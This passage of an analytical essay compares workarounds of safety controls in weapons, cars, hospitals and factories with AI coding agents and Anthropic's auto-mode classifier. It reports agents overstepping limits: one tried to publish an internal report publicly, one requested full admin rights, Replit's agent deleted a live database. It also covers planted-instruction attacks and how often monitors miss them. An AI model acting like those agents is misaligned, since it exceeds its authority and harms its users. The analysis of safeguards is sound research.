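The best-documented case of users changing Maven went through official channels. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps tried the software in repeated exercises while engineers altered it in response to soldiers' feedback. The Corps estimated that about 20 people could then do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in 2003. *Machine Failing* recommends developing software with users in this way, which removes some of the reasons for workarounds. But a smaller team has fewer people who might notice an error by chance, as the Israeli officer did.

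Unofficial changes are easier to find in the older accidents. The F-16 squadron leader who obtained the helicopter schedule gave his pilots information they could use without anyone else's help. The Patriot commanders' standby order worked only if headquarters knew what mode each battery was in. That is probably why the squadron leader's change worked and the Patriot commanders' did not. Soldiers who add their own check to an AI targeting tool would have the same problem as the Patriot commanders whenever the check depends on a setting that someone else controls.

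### What secrecy hides

The official inquiries are the strongest sources on what happened, because investigators could test equipment and question witnesses. Hawley's study is better on why crews trusted Patriot, a question the official summary covers in one sentence. Anonymous testimony is weaker than both because outsiders cannot check who the officers were or how typical their habits were, but it may be the only account of how officers carried out checks in practice.

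Even the official record has gaps. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified. The Pentagon refused to let GAO interview the officers who had handled the 1994 disciplinary cases, so GAO could not rule out improper pressure on those officers.

Openness can also make testimony less reliable. On the day of the helicopter shootdown, the military began a safety investigation in which it would have promised witnesses confidentiality. The Secretary of Defense replaced it the same day with an inquiry that allowed more public disclosure but could also lead to prosecutions. The lead pilot first stated that the encrypted check had been positive. Nine days later he told the board that the signal had lasted only a second and attributed it to a fault. Leveson and colleagues warn that the threat of prison is a good reason to discount the pilots' explanations.

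Secrecy hides the errors that people caught more completely than the ones they missed. Judging how much a human check protects requires knowing how often crews held fire on friendly aircraft and how often officers rejected targets the software proposed. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot's automatic mode nearly led to attacks on friendly aircraft in 1991. A careful count of those near misses could have warned the Army 12 years before a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado.

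## Do bans and tamper-proofing work?

The case for forbidding workarounds is strongest where the harm can't be undone. A programmer can restore deleted files from a backup but can't recall a customer list that an agent has published. Some harms also fall on people who never accepted the risk. In March 2023, for example, a Tesla travelling at highway speed in North Carolina hit a child getting off a school bus. Users also often can't see what else depends on a control. Bayer's operators had no obvious way of knowing that engineers had sized the pressure relief system assuming the interlocks would be on.

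In each of these situations, a user who weighs only their own burdens and experience may make the wrong decision, so it makes sense to take that decision away from them. But a ban protects people only if users obey it or a machine enforces it.

### Tesla's attention checks

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, while its Full Self-Driving system (FSD) also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. Both require an attentive driver, so the car checks for hands on the wheel and, if it has a cabin camera, monitors the driver's eyes and head.

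American regulators first acted against a product that defeated the check. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced in *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) that it had ordered a company to stop selling the "Autopilot Buddy", a device whose main function was to disable the warning that sounds when drivers take their hands off the wheel. The agency could act because it regulates car accessories. The seller was easy to find because it advertised, but there is no seller to pursue when a driver fools the check with a household object.

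Fooling the check was only part of the problem. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. Investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 frontal crashes. In 59 of these, it was at least five seconds, during which a car going 70 miles per hour travels more than 500 feet.

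These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for attention. A few may have used a device to fool the sensor, which can produce the same log as a real hand. But a driver can also hold the wheel without watching the road, and a ban on cheating doesn't prevent that. The figures don't show how common such inattention was, because they cover only crashes and leave out drivers who braked in time.

NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched off its steering when they succeeded. Other manufacturers' systems paused and then resumed steering. Tesla's design therefore discouraged the driver involvement that its attention check was meant to ensure.

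In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to update their software. The update enlarged the warnings on some models and monitored drivers more strictly just after they turned Autopilot on and when they approached traffic controls off the highway. Drivers lost Autopilot for a week if the system repeatedly cut them off for inattention.

Another change dealt with drivers who cancelled the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. With the new setting, both would switch off together and the car would slow noticeably. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), however, owners of recalled cars had to find this setting in a menu and turn it on, and they could turn it off again while driving. Drivers who don't know that the cruise control can stay on without the steering have little reason to look for the setting.

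NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had received the recall's new software by January 2026, but that figure doesn't measure whether drivers watch the road. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA opened a review of the remedy after 20 crashes in cars that already had it. When the agency's testers obscured the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the recall.

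The 20 crashes after the recall don't prove that it failed, because crashes may have become less frequent. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month, compared with fewer than five a month after the recall. But the later count was preliminary and left out cars without the new software, so it's unclear how much of the fall was real.

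Attention has since moved to FSD, which the recall did not cover. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by cars using it, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks whether the system adequately warns drivers of what it is about to do. NHTSA also escalated a separate investigation concerning poor visibility after nine reported crashes, one of them fatal. That investigation covers 3.2 million cars, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

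In September 2026 Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on 43 videos that NBC News had found of Tesla drivers apparently asleep or distracted. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, adds that drivers in California had received 13 citations. Neither number measures how many drivers sleep at the wheel, because most don't film themselves and the police rarely see them. One owner who sleeps while the car drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." This change in attitude is close to what Vaughan calls normalization.

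Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encouraged drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detected that they were drowsy. Tesla forbids inattention, so offering its system to tired drivers gives them conflicting instructions. The problem isn't limited to Tesla. In 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, and it called for better driver monitoring and stronger federal standards.

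The Dutch vehicle regulator approved a supervised version of FSD in April 2026, provided that drivers first complete a tutorial and pass a quiz. Drivers who learn the rule this way can still fall asleep. The regulator's assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check how well the attention monitoring performed.

### Scanning targets in hospitals

Hospitals can measure compliance much more easily than traffic police can, because the barcode software records every scan. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, bases a target on these records. To meet the standard in its *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital's nurses must scan both the patient and the drug for 95% of the doses they give at the bedside. The hospital must also have the barcode system in all the relevant units, five kinds of decision support in the software, and at least six of eight practices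 for preventing workarounds.

Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* reports that about 88% of hospitals now meet the standard, up from 47% in 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Leapfrog Group Analyzes Hospital Data on CPOE, Bar Code Medication Administration* gives 45% for 2018. Part of the rise may come from changes to the standard, since Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group* describes an earlier version that required seven kinds of decision support instead of five.

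Scanning is worth encouraging. Leapfrog Group cites a study at one teaching hospital in which errors other than giving a drug at the wrong time fell by 41% after the hospital introduced a barcode system. But a hospital that meets the 95% scanning target can still leave many doses unchecked. At 300,000 doses a month, roughly the number at the East Coast hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, up to 15,000 a month could go unscanned.

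The recorded scanning rate can also rise by more than the protection does. Suppose nurses properly scan 80% of doses and their managers demand 95%. If nurses reach the target by scanning real wristbands, the share of unchecked doses falls from 20% to 5%. But if two thirds of the additional scans are of copies kept away from the patient, 15% of doses still have no real identity check, while the record shows only 5%. Managers also lose overrides marked "wristband unreadable", which they could have used to find out what to repair.

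This means a high rate alone can't show whether a hospital's scans are genuine. It doesn't establish that hospitals with high rates are cheating, and nobody has counted false scans across the hospitals that meet the standard. Leapfrog's required practices are a sensible response because they include a help desk, backup equipment and direct observation of nurses. An observer can see a nurse scan a copy, and spare equipment removes one reason to do it.

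Sometimes staff don't know they are breaking a rule. Drug Topics' *Improving bar code medication administration in limited stay facilities* describes a group of cancer infusion centres that raised their average scanning rate from 78% to 96% during 2021. Staff at one centre had thought that only chemotherapy drugs needed scanning, not the drugs patients take beforehand. Explaining the rule would have been enough there, and a penalty would have punished staff for a misunderstanding.

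### Bans on AI tools at work

Employers who forbid AI tools often fear a leak they can't reverse. Samsung banned generative AI on company devices in 2023 after engineers put source code into ChatGPT. An employer can block a website on its own network, but it can't see what employees type into their personal phones.

The best survey evidence suggests that many employees ignore the rules. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to free public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

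But only about two in five said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so some of the others may have broken general confidentiality rules, or rules they only assumed existed. The survey shows that written policies don't control use very well, but it doesn't show whether a ban reduces use, because it didn't compare companies that ban AI with similar companies that provide an approved tool.

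A more direct test of a ban came in 2026, when the machine-learning conference ICML barred some of its reviewers from using language models. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make a model leave recognisable phrases in its review. They caught about 500 reviewers who had agreed to the rule, and rejected papers that those reviewers had submitted. The method could catch only people who gave the file to a model and kept the phrases, so the true number was probably higher. Other reviewers were working under a more permissive rule, so people may break a ban even when they have agreed to it and an alternative exists.

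An employee who uses a personal account to get around a ban also bypasses the employer's controls on its own tools. The ban has then failed, and the employer goes without the protection an approved tool would have given.

### Settings that users cannot change

Labs can let a deployer's administrators lock settings that users would otherwise control. In Claude Code, administrators can choose the permission mode sessions start in, turn off auto mode, or disable bypass mode. Anthropic reports that Garner Health used such settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, replacing lists of allowed commands that people had maintained by hand.

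In auto mode, Claude Code suspends a user's allow-rules if they are broad enough to run any program, such as the python rule, because they would let commands skip the AI reviewer. The rules stay in the user's settings file and take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. An administrator who wants the reviewer to check those commands therefore has to make auto mode the default and also prevent users from leaving it.

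Auto mode also has "hard denies", which are actions that Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve, whatever the user says. They include sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own rules. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it.

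But "never" applies only within auto mode, and a user can still leave that mode or run the command personally. The reviewer can also miss the action. When the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, the reviewer at first missed 12%, and still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that these attacks were deliberately difficult and that 7% is not the rate in ordinary use. Claude Code also falls back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the user may be tired of prompts by then.

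A prohibition is stronger when it is enforced outside the agent. In another incident at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch. If the agent's account had lacked permission to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even if the reviewer had missed it and the user had approved it. The drawback is that someone with more authority must do the job when it's legitimate.

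The protection from locking bypass mode also depends on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether agents would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in material they read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 19% of attempts with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Anthropic's newest models followed them in 0.09% of attempts in bypass mode and never in auto mode. Locking these unrestricted modes would have prevented many successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol but almost none on Anthropic's models, because so few succeeded. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison, and OpenAI has since changed its reviewer. The test didn't measure agents' own mistakes, which can do just as much damage in bypass mode.

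### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. A provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. It must remove or reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, so a warning in the manual isn't enough if a practical design change would help.

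The Act also requires human oversight, which limits how tamper-proof a system can be. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. Providers must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. An employer that prevented recruiters from overriding a hiring system's rejections would undermine the oversight the law requires.

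For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it. This resembles the second-nurse check in hospitals and could fail the same way if the second person signs without looking.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because someone who can't delay a decision can do little with a warning.

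The Act's bans, such as the one on AI that manipulates people in seriously harmful ways, have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

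These duties cover few of the controls that frontline users have been changing. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws. An ordinary programming agent isn't high-risk unless someone uses it for one of the listed purposes.

### When a ban holds

A ban is most likely to work when breaking it leaves a trace that people can't easily fake. NHTSA could find the seller of the Autopilot Buddy, and a hospital can find a missing scan. A sleeping driver and a scan of a copied wristband are harder to detect, so stricter penalties would mostly catch careless people and miss those who hide what they do.

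People also need a permitted way to do the job. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. According to Anthropic, auto mode has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. That figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, but the engineers could keep working with a control still on. Bayer's operators couldn't keep working with the interlock on because their heater couldn't reach the temperature it required.

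Bans also depend on managers obeying them. At Bayer, supervisors stayed logged in so that operators could bypass controls, and German firms where superiors knew of bypassed machine guards also reported more bypassing. Employees will reasonably conclude that a rule is optional if their manager praises the output and doesn't ask how they produced it.

Where these conditions are missing, a ban can make the remaining workarounds more dangerous by leading users to hide them. Suppose nurses on a ward openly skip the scan for 100 doses a week, and a colleague who checks each label catches half of the errors, leaving the same risk as 50 unchecked doses. If a ban makes the nurses hide the practice, the colleague no longer checks, and every dose they still give without a scan carries the full risk. The ban then makes patients safer only if it prevents more than half of the skipped scans.

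## Redesigning controls around how people use them

Bayer's operators bypassed an interlock because their heater could not reach the temperature it required, and penalties could not have solved that problem. Redesign addresses such obstacles directly. Designers can make a control less of a nuisance, allow people to switch it off under stated conditions, or have software do the routine checking. Each of these changes can appear to weaken the control on paper, so they are worthwhile only if people then leave more of the protection in place.

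### Removing the reason to bypass a machine guard

Designers following ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks, should consider whether workers will have a motive to defeat an interlock, remove that motive if possible, and otherwise make the interlock harder to defeat. Germany's accident insurers offer an assessment matrix for finding the motive. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes the matrix as one of several tools that followed the insurers' survey of bypassed machines, along with an app and examples of guards that don't get in the operator's way.

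The matrix has a row for each task, including cleaning and setup as well as production. For each, the assessor records whether the machine has a suitable operating mode and whether the worker can do the task with the safeguard in place. The assessor then rates what the worker would gain from bypassing the safeguard, such as a better view or greater precision, as nothing (0), slight (+) or substantial (++).

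*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial of a longer tool of this kind, which lists 72 possible incentives to bypass a safeguard. Five safety practitioners at four companies applied it to 37 tasks on 18 machines. One task was adjusting the conveyor speed on a bagging machine, behind an interlocked gate. Workers were already bypassing the gate, and the practitioners identified 18 incentives to do so. At least half of these had a strong effect, which gave the task the tool's highest rating.

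One incentive to bypass the safeguard was that the machine had no mode for making the adjustment, so workers couldn't do it with the safeguard in place. For such tasks, the study suggests a special mode in which the machine runs at perhaps a quarter of its normal speed, and only while the worker holds down a control. That may not be enough here, since someone setting a conveyor's speed needs to see it running at that speed. A speed control outside the gate and a window in the gate might work better.

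If they did, they would remove about 11 of the 18 incentives, including poor access, repeated reaching into the danger zone and lost time. The other seven, which include habit, time pressure and managers who tolerate bypassing, would matter less, because a worker in a hurry has no reason to open the gate if keeping it closed is just as quick.

Workers had bypassed the safeguard in 20 of the cases the practitioners assessed, and in 17 of these the practitioners recorded that the task required removing it. Apfeld and colleagues found that the safeguard made the job impossible in only 9% of cases. The difference may come from the method, because the practitioners used a checklist, which prompts people to tick everything that applies, whereas Apfeld and colleagues asked an open question about what the operator gained. Eight of the 17 cases also came from a single paper company.

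The tool's ratings are less useful than its list of incentives. A maintenance task on a baling press had 40 incentives to bypass a light curtain but was rated only a "moderate" risk because nobody had bypassed the curtain yet. Several tasks on a coating machine had just two incentives but were rated "significant" because workers were already bypassing the guard. A factory choosing a new machine has no history of bypassing to consider, so it should look at the incentives. The trial tested only the tool, so it doesn't show how much bypassing falls after a redesign.

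### Fewer and better alarms

Refineries and chemical plants have numerical limits on how many alarms one operator should have to handle. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide from the British engineering users' association EEMUA, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms, while more than 100 is definitely excessive. The American standard ISA-18.2 has similar limits, with about 150 alarms a day considered acceptable and about 300 the most an operator can manage.

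By this measure, the programmer in the earlier example who gets 200 permission prompts in an eight-hour day has about four times the acceptable load. But a low rate doesn't guarantee people will trust an alarm. Guam's low-altitude alarm produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day, well within the limit, and almost none that required action. The process-industry guidance also says every alarm should require a definite response from the operator. A message that requires no response belongs in a log or on a status display.

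Many of a hospital ward's alarms can be unnecessary. Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that one cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center had cut the audible alarms from its heart monitors by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. Staff had widened the default heart-rate limits and dropped lower-level warnings that sounded and then reset themselves. They reclassified the alarms that mattered as crisis alarms, which a nurse had to attend to.

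Even after the change, the ward had about one alarm a minute, although several nurses shared them. The result comes from a single ward, and a ward can't easily tell whether it has silenced a rare but important warning. A hospital that makes such a change should therefore review emergencies to check whether the old settings would have given an earlier alarm.

### Permits for switching a control off

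Some work, such as testing a control or repairing one of its sensors, requires the control to be off. A plant can issue a permit that names the control, the reason for turning it off, when staff must restore it, and what will protect people in the meantime. Someone who is not under pressure to finish the job should approve the permit.

The cost of a bypass depends partly on how reliable the control is to begin with. Suppose a protective system has 0.02 dangerous hidden failures a year, or one every 50 years, and staff test it once a year. A hidden failure remains until the next test, which is half a year away on average. The expected time without protection each year is therefore

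*0.02 failures × 0.5 years = 0.01 years, or about 88 hours.*

The system is unavailable about 1% of the time. If staff also bypass it for 88 hours a year, this roughly doubles to 2%. If the plant needs the system once every ten years on average, an accident would then happen about every 500 years instead of every 1,000. Testing every six months would halve the time lost to hidden failures, offsetting 44 of the 88 hours.

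This calculation assumes that the plant is no more likely to need the system during the bypass than at any other time. At Bayer, operators bypassed the interlock during start-ups, when they were most likely to need it. If a dangerous situation is ten times as likely during the bypass, the 88 hours carry as much risk as 880 hours of bypass at ordinary times, and the total risk is 11 times what it was with no bypass.

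A compensating check can remove much of the added risk. If a person watching the temperature catches nine out of ten dangerous situations, 88 hours of bypass add as much risk as about nine unwatched hours. The check works only if the person knows what to look for and isn't also trying to get the plant running.

The time limit can matter even more. Suppose each bypass is meant to last eight hours, but after one in every 100 bypasses, staff forget to restore the system and nobody notices until the yearly test. A forgotten bypass then lasts about 4,380 hours on average, so forgetting adds about 44 hours to the average bypass. A timer that restores the system automatically, or a tag like the one the Lanzarote mechanics failed to use, would prevent most of those extra hours.

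### False satellite signals and terrain warnings

Since late 2023, airline crews have had to decide when to switch off terrain warnings because of **spoofing**, the transmission of false satellite signals that aircraft GPS receivers accept as real. Most of it comes from armed forces near conflict zones. A false position or altitude can set off the terrain warning when no mountain is near. One Boeing 777 pilot told AFP, in a report carried by the newspaper Dawn, that pull-up alarms had sounded while crews were cruising higher than any mountain.

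Obeying a false alarm can be dangerous. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) includes records from one air traffic control centre, where over seven months controllers reported 36 terrain alarms and eight unexpected climbs caused by spoofing. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), notes that a "pull up" alarm takes priority over alerts about other aircraft. A crew climbing in response to a false terrain alarm may therefore get less help in avoiding another aircraft.

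Ignoring the alarms is also dangerous. OPSGROUP found that crews had become so used to false alarms that they reacted late, which it called a normalization of deviance. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, warns that after a false alarm, a pilot may be tempted to disregard a real one.

Crews also had little guidance, and some made up their own procedures. According to OPSGROUP, many believed that disconnecting GPS from the navigation computer would also protect the terrain warning system, but that system has its own GPS feed.

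The workgroup turned pilots' best practices into a procedure with conditions. Crews may inhibit the look-ahead terrain alerts, which depend on GPS, if their airline has approved this and they are at cruising altitude. They set a reminder to undo every changed setting. They tie it to a place on the route instead of a time, which is sensible because spoofing can also change the aircraft's clock. They must still obey the basic ground-proximity alerts immediately. Those alerts use a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, and spoofing doesn't affect it.

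Hageland's pilots silenced their terrain alerts when flying low, where they most needed them. Inhibiting the look-ahead alerts on an airliner in cruise is much safer, because the plane is usually far above any terrain and the crew loses almost nothing. The main danger is that the crew forgets to restore the alerts before descending.

How easily pilots forget that the inhibit is on depends on the equipment. Honeywell's *MK V & MK VII EGPWS Pilot Guide* (2000) explains that the inhibit stays on until someone switches it off by hand, and that some aircraft show no "terrain inoperative" message while it is on. The system described in Garmin's *Inhibiting FLTA Alerts* shows on its display that the alerts are inhibited.

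The conditions for inhibiting terrain alerts also vary. Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing* tells pilots that they may inhibit nuisance alerts if they wish, which leaves much more to the individual crew. EASA recommends, but does not require, that airlines write the manufacturers' instructions into their standard procedures and train crews to deal with spoofing. Airlines could find out whether reminders to turn the alerts back on work by counting flights that landed with them still inhibited.

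Even a crew that remembers to turn the terrain warning system back on may not get a working one, because a receiver can keep false data after the spoofing ends. *GNSS RFI A Manufacturers' Perspective* (Murphy, 2026) reports Boeing data on 305,510 flights by 777s and 787s, mostly between June 2024 and May 2025. About 30% had symptoms of GPS interference, and 92% of those recovered before landing. The other 8%, roughly 7,200 flights, still had a problem during the approach, when terrain warnings matter most. Most of the affected flights had lost the GPS signal rather than received a false position, and many of the 7,200 would therefore have had missing alerts rather than false ones.

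The procedure was meant to reduce the effects of spoofing until manufacturers could fix the equipment, but the interference has continued. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that GPS losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. A better remedy would be a terrain warning that can detect a bad position. Honeywell's *Addressing the jamming and spoofing challenge* describes work on alert logic that would produce fewer nuisance alarms and could use other sources of position. A European task force has pressed manufacturers to speed up such updates, but Murphy still listed Boeing's update as in progress in August 2026.

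### Sandboxes and their upkeep

For an AI agent's user, a sandbox plays the same role as a window in a machine guard. Because the sandbox limits what the agent can do, much of the work can go ahead without an approval prompt.

Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Users who tire of this upkeep may loosen the sandbox's limits too much. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's programming agent deleted a live database. The sandbox had allowed it to change live systems during what was supposed to be development work.

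### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a safer choice for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts, but still advised using it on an isolated machine.

Many actions never reach the classifier, the AI reviewer that replaces most of the prompts. The agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, because version control records the changes. The classifier reviews most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages or changing files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules but keeps narrow ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend can't be complete.

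The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to approve something, and text planted by an attacker in those files and pages doesn't reach it directly. But the classifier also lacks some useful facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

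Its default instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, turning off logging, or sending internal data elsewhere. Users can add rules and exceptions and list the services they trust. At first, that list contains only the project's own code repository. A separate filter scans incoming material for planted instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

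The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' ordinary work, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
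|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions, but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses in a sample of 52. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

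Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. With both stages, the classifier would block about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be correct. With only the first stage, it would catch one more dangerous action but block about 850 harmless ones, so about one block in 90 would be correct. People would soon stop taking alarms from the first stage alone seriously.

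A false alarm is also less disruptive in auto mode than in a cockpit or on a hospital ward. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. The agent usually then tries something else, and a block interrupts the user only when the agent needs permission or keeps getting blocked.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

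### From option to default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Enterprise customers and people using the model through cloud providers still had to choose it, so that administrators had time to review the change. In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps.

A new default mainly affects people who have never changed the setting. Users who had chosen a different mode kept it, though some got a one-time offer to switch. A programmer who had made bypass mode their default could therefore keep working without any checks, even though auto mode was designed for such people. Before the change, a quarter of sessions started in bypass mode. Measuring that share again would show how many of these users have switched.

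Anthropic supported the change with the comparison of flagged sessions described earlier, in which 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of manual ones. Differences in flagging, the kind of work or other factors could explain the gap.

In May and June, auto mode was still optional, so its users had chosen it. They may have been more experienced or more careful than the people who later got it by default. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

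The way Anthropic selected the sessions could also have favoured auto mode. If a blocked action makes the safety systems more likely to flag a session, the auto mode group will include many sessions in which the classifier stopped the agent from doing something dangerous. Those sessions contain no harm, so they lower the percentage. For example, if 24 of 400 flagged sessions contained serious harm, the rate would be 6%. Adding 600 sessions flagged only because of a block would reduce it to 2.4% without preventing any harm. Anthropic hasn't said whether blocks affect flagging.

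The switch in August allows a better test. Anthropic could compare all sessions, flagged or not, from the same accounts before and after the change, with business customers who didn't yet have the new default as a comparison group. This would remove most of the difference between people who choose auto mode and people who don't.

Auto mode also seems to help people get more done. Users at business and team customers that adopted it completed about 25% more code changes. This figure has the same self-selection problem, since productive teams may adopt new tools sooner. But if even part of the gain is real, it gives people a reason to keep the control on, which permission prompts never did.

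### Access by application

Some professionals need a model to do things its safeguards are meant to prevent. A security researcher looking for a flaw in a program may send the same request as a criminal looking for a way in. A classifier given only the request can't reliably distinguish the two users. If it blocks both, the researcher has a motive to disguise the request or switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

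One solution is to check the person instead of the request. In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

This is a kind of authorised bypass, but it can cover all of an organisation's work for months, whereas a plant's permit covers one job for a few hours. A mistake in approving an applicant, or a stolen password, could therefore expose far more than a single classifier error. Making access expire unless the organisation renews it, and having someone check the records for unusual use, would restore some of a permit's limits. An application process also tends to favour established organisations, so an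 independent researcher with a legitimate purpose may still have a reason to look for a workaround.

### The vendor's judgement in place of the user's

A critic could say that auto mode solves approval fatigue by moving the decision from the user to the company that sells the agent. Wang and colleagues make much of the case for this objection. They agree that people approve prompts carelessly, but argue that people can't be removed from the process. Users' instructions are often vague, and sometimes only the user knows the missing information, so no model, however capable, can supply it. An attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it.

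They also point out that all 21 agent products they examined in April 2026 kept people involved in security decisions, and take this as evidence that human participation is more reliable. That argument was never very strong, because companies may have kept people involved out of caution or habit, and it became weaker four months later, when Anthropic made a classifier the default reviewer.

The objection also depends on the user having exercised judgement before. This is doubtful for most permission prompts, since Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. But Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

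The concern about the vendor is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic sells the agent, writes the default rules, published most of the evidence that those rules work, and benefits when agents run longer without interruption. Many people also use the same classifier, so a blind spot in it affects all of them. Outside testers have examined auto mode, but users could judge it better if Anthropic regularly published how often it blocks harmless actions and misses dangerous ones in ordinary use.

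Wang and colleagues are most clearly right about consent. The classifier's typical mistake is to recognise a dangerous action but wrongly infer that the user wanted it, and only the user can correct this. Asking about every action the first stage flags would bring back the old problem, with about 85 prompts for every 1,000 ordinary actions. But users can add an ask rule for the few commands they would never want an agent to run on inferred consent, such as one that overwrites the project's history. Claude Code applies these rules before the classifier, so the user still decides whether those commands run.

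## Learning from workarounds and from users' own additions

If thousands of programmers add a rule that makes the AI ask before running a particular command, the lab's default for that command is probably too loose. A lab that collected this information could fix the default before an accident. Airlines have collected similar information for decades by inviting staff to report mistakes and by watching crews on ordinary flights.

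### Confidential reports in aviation

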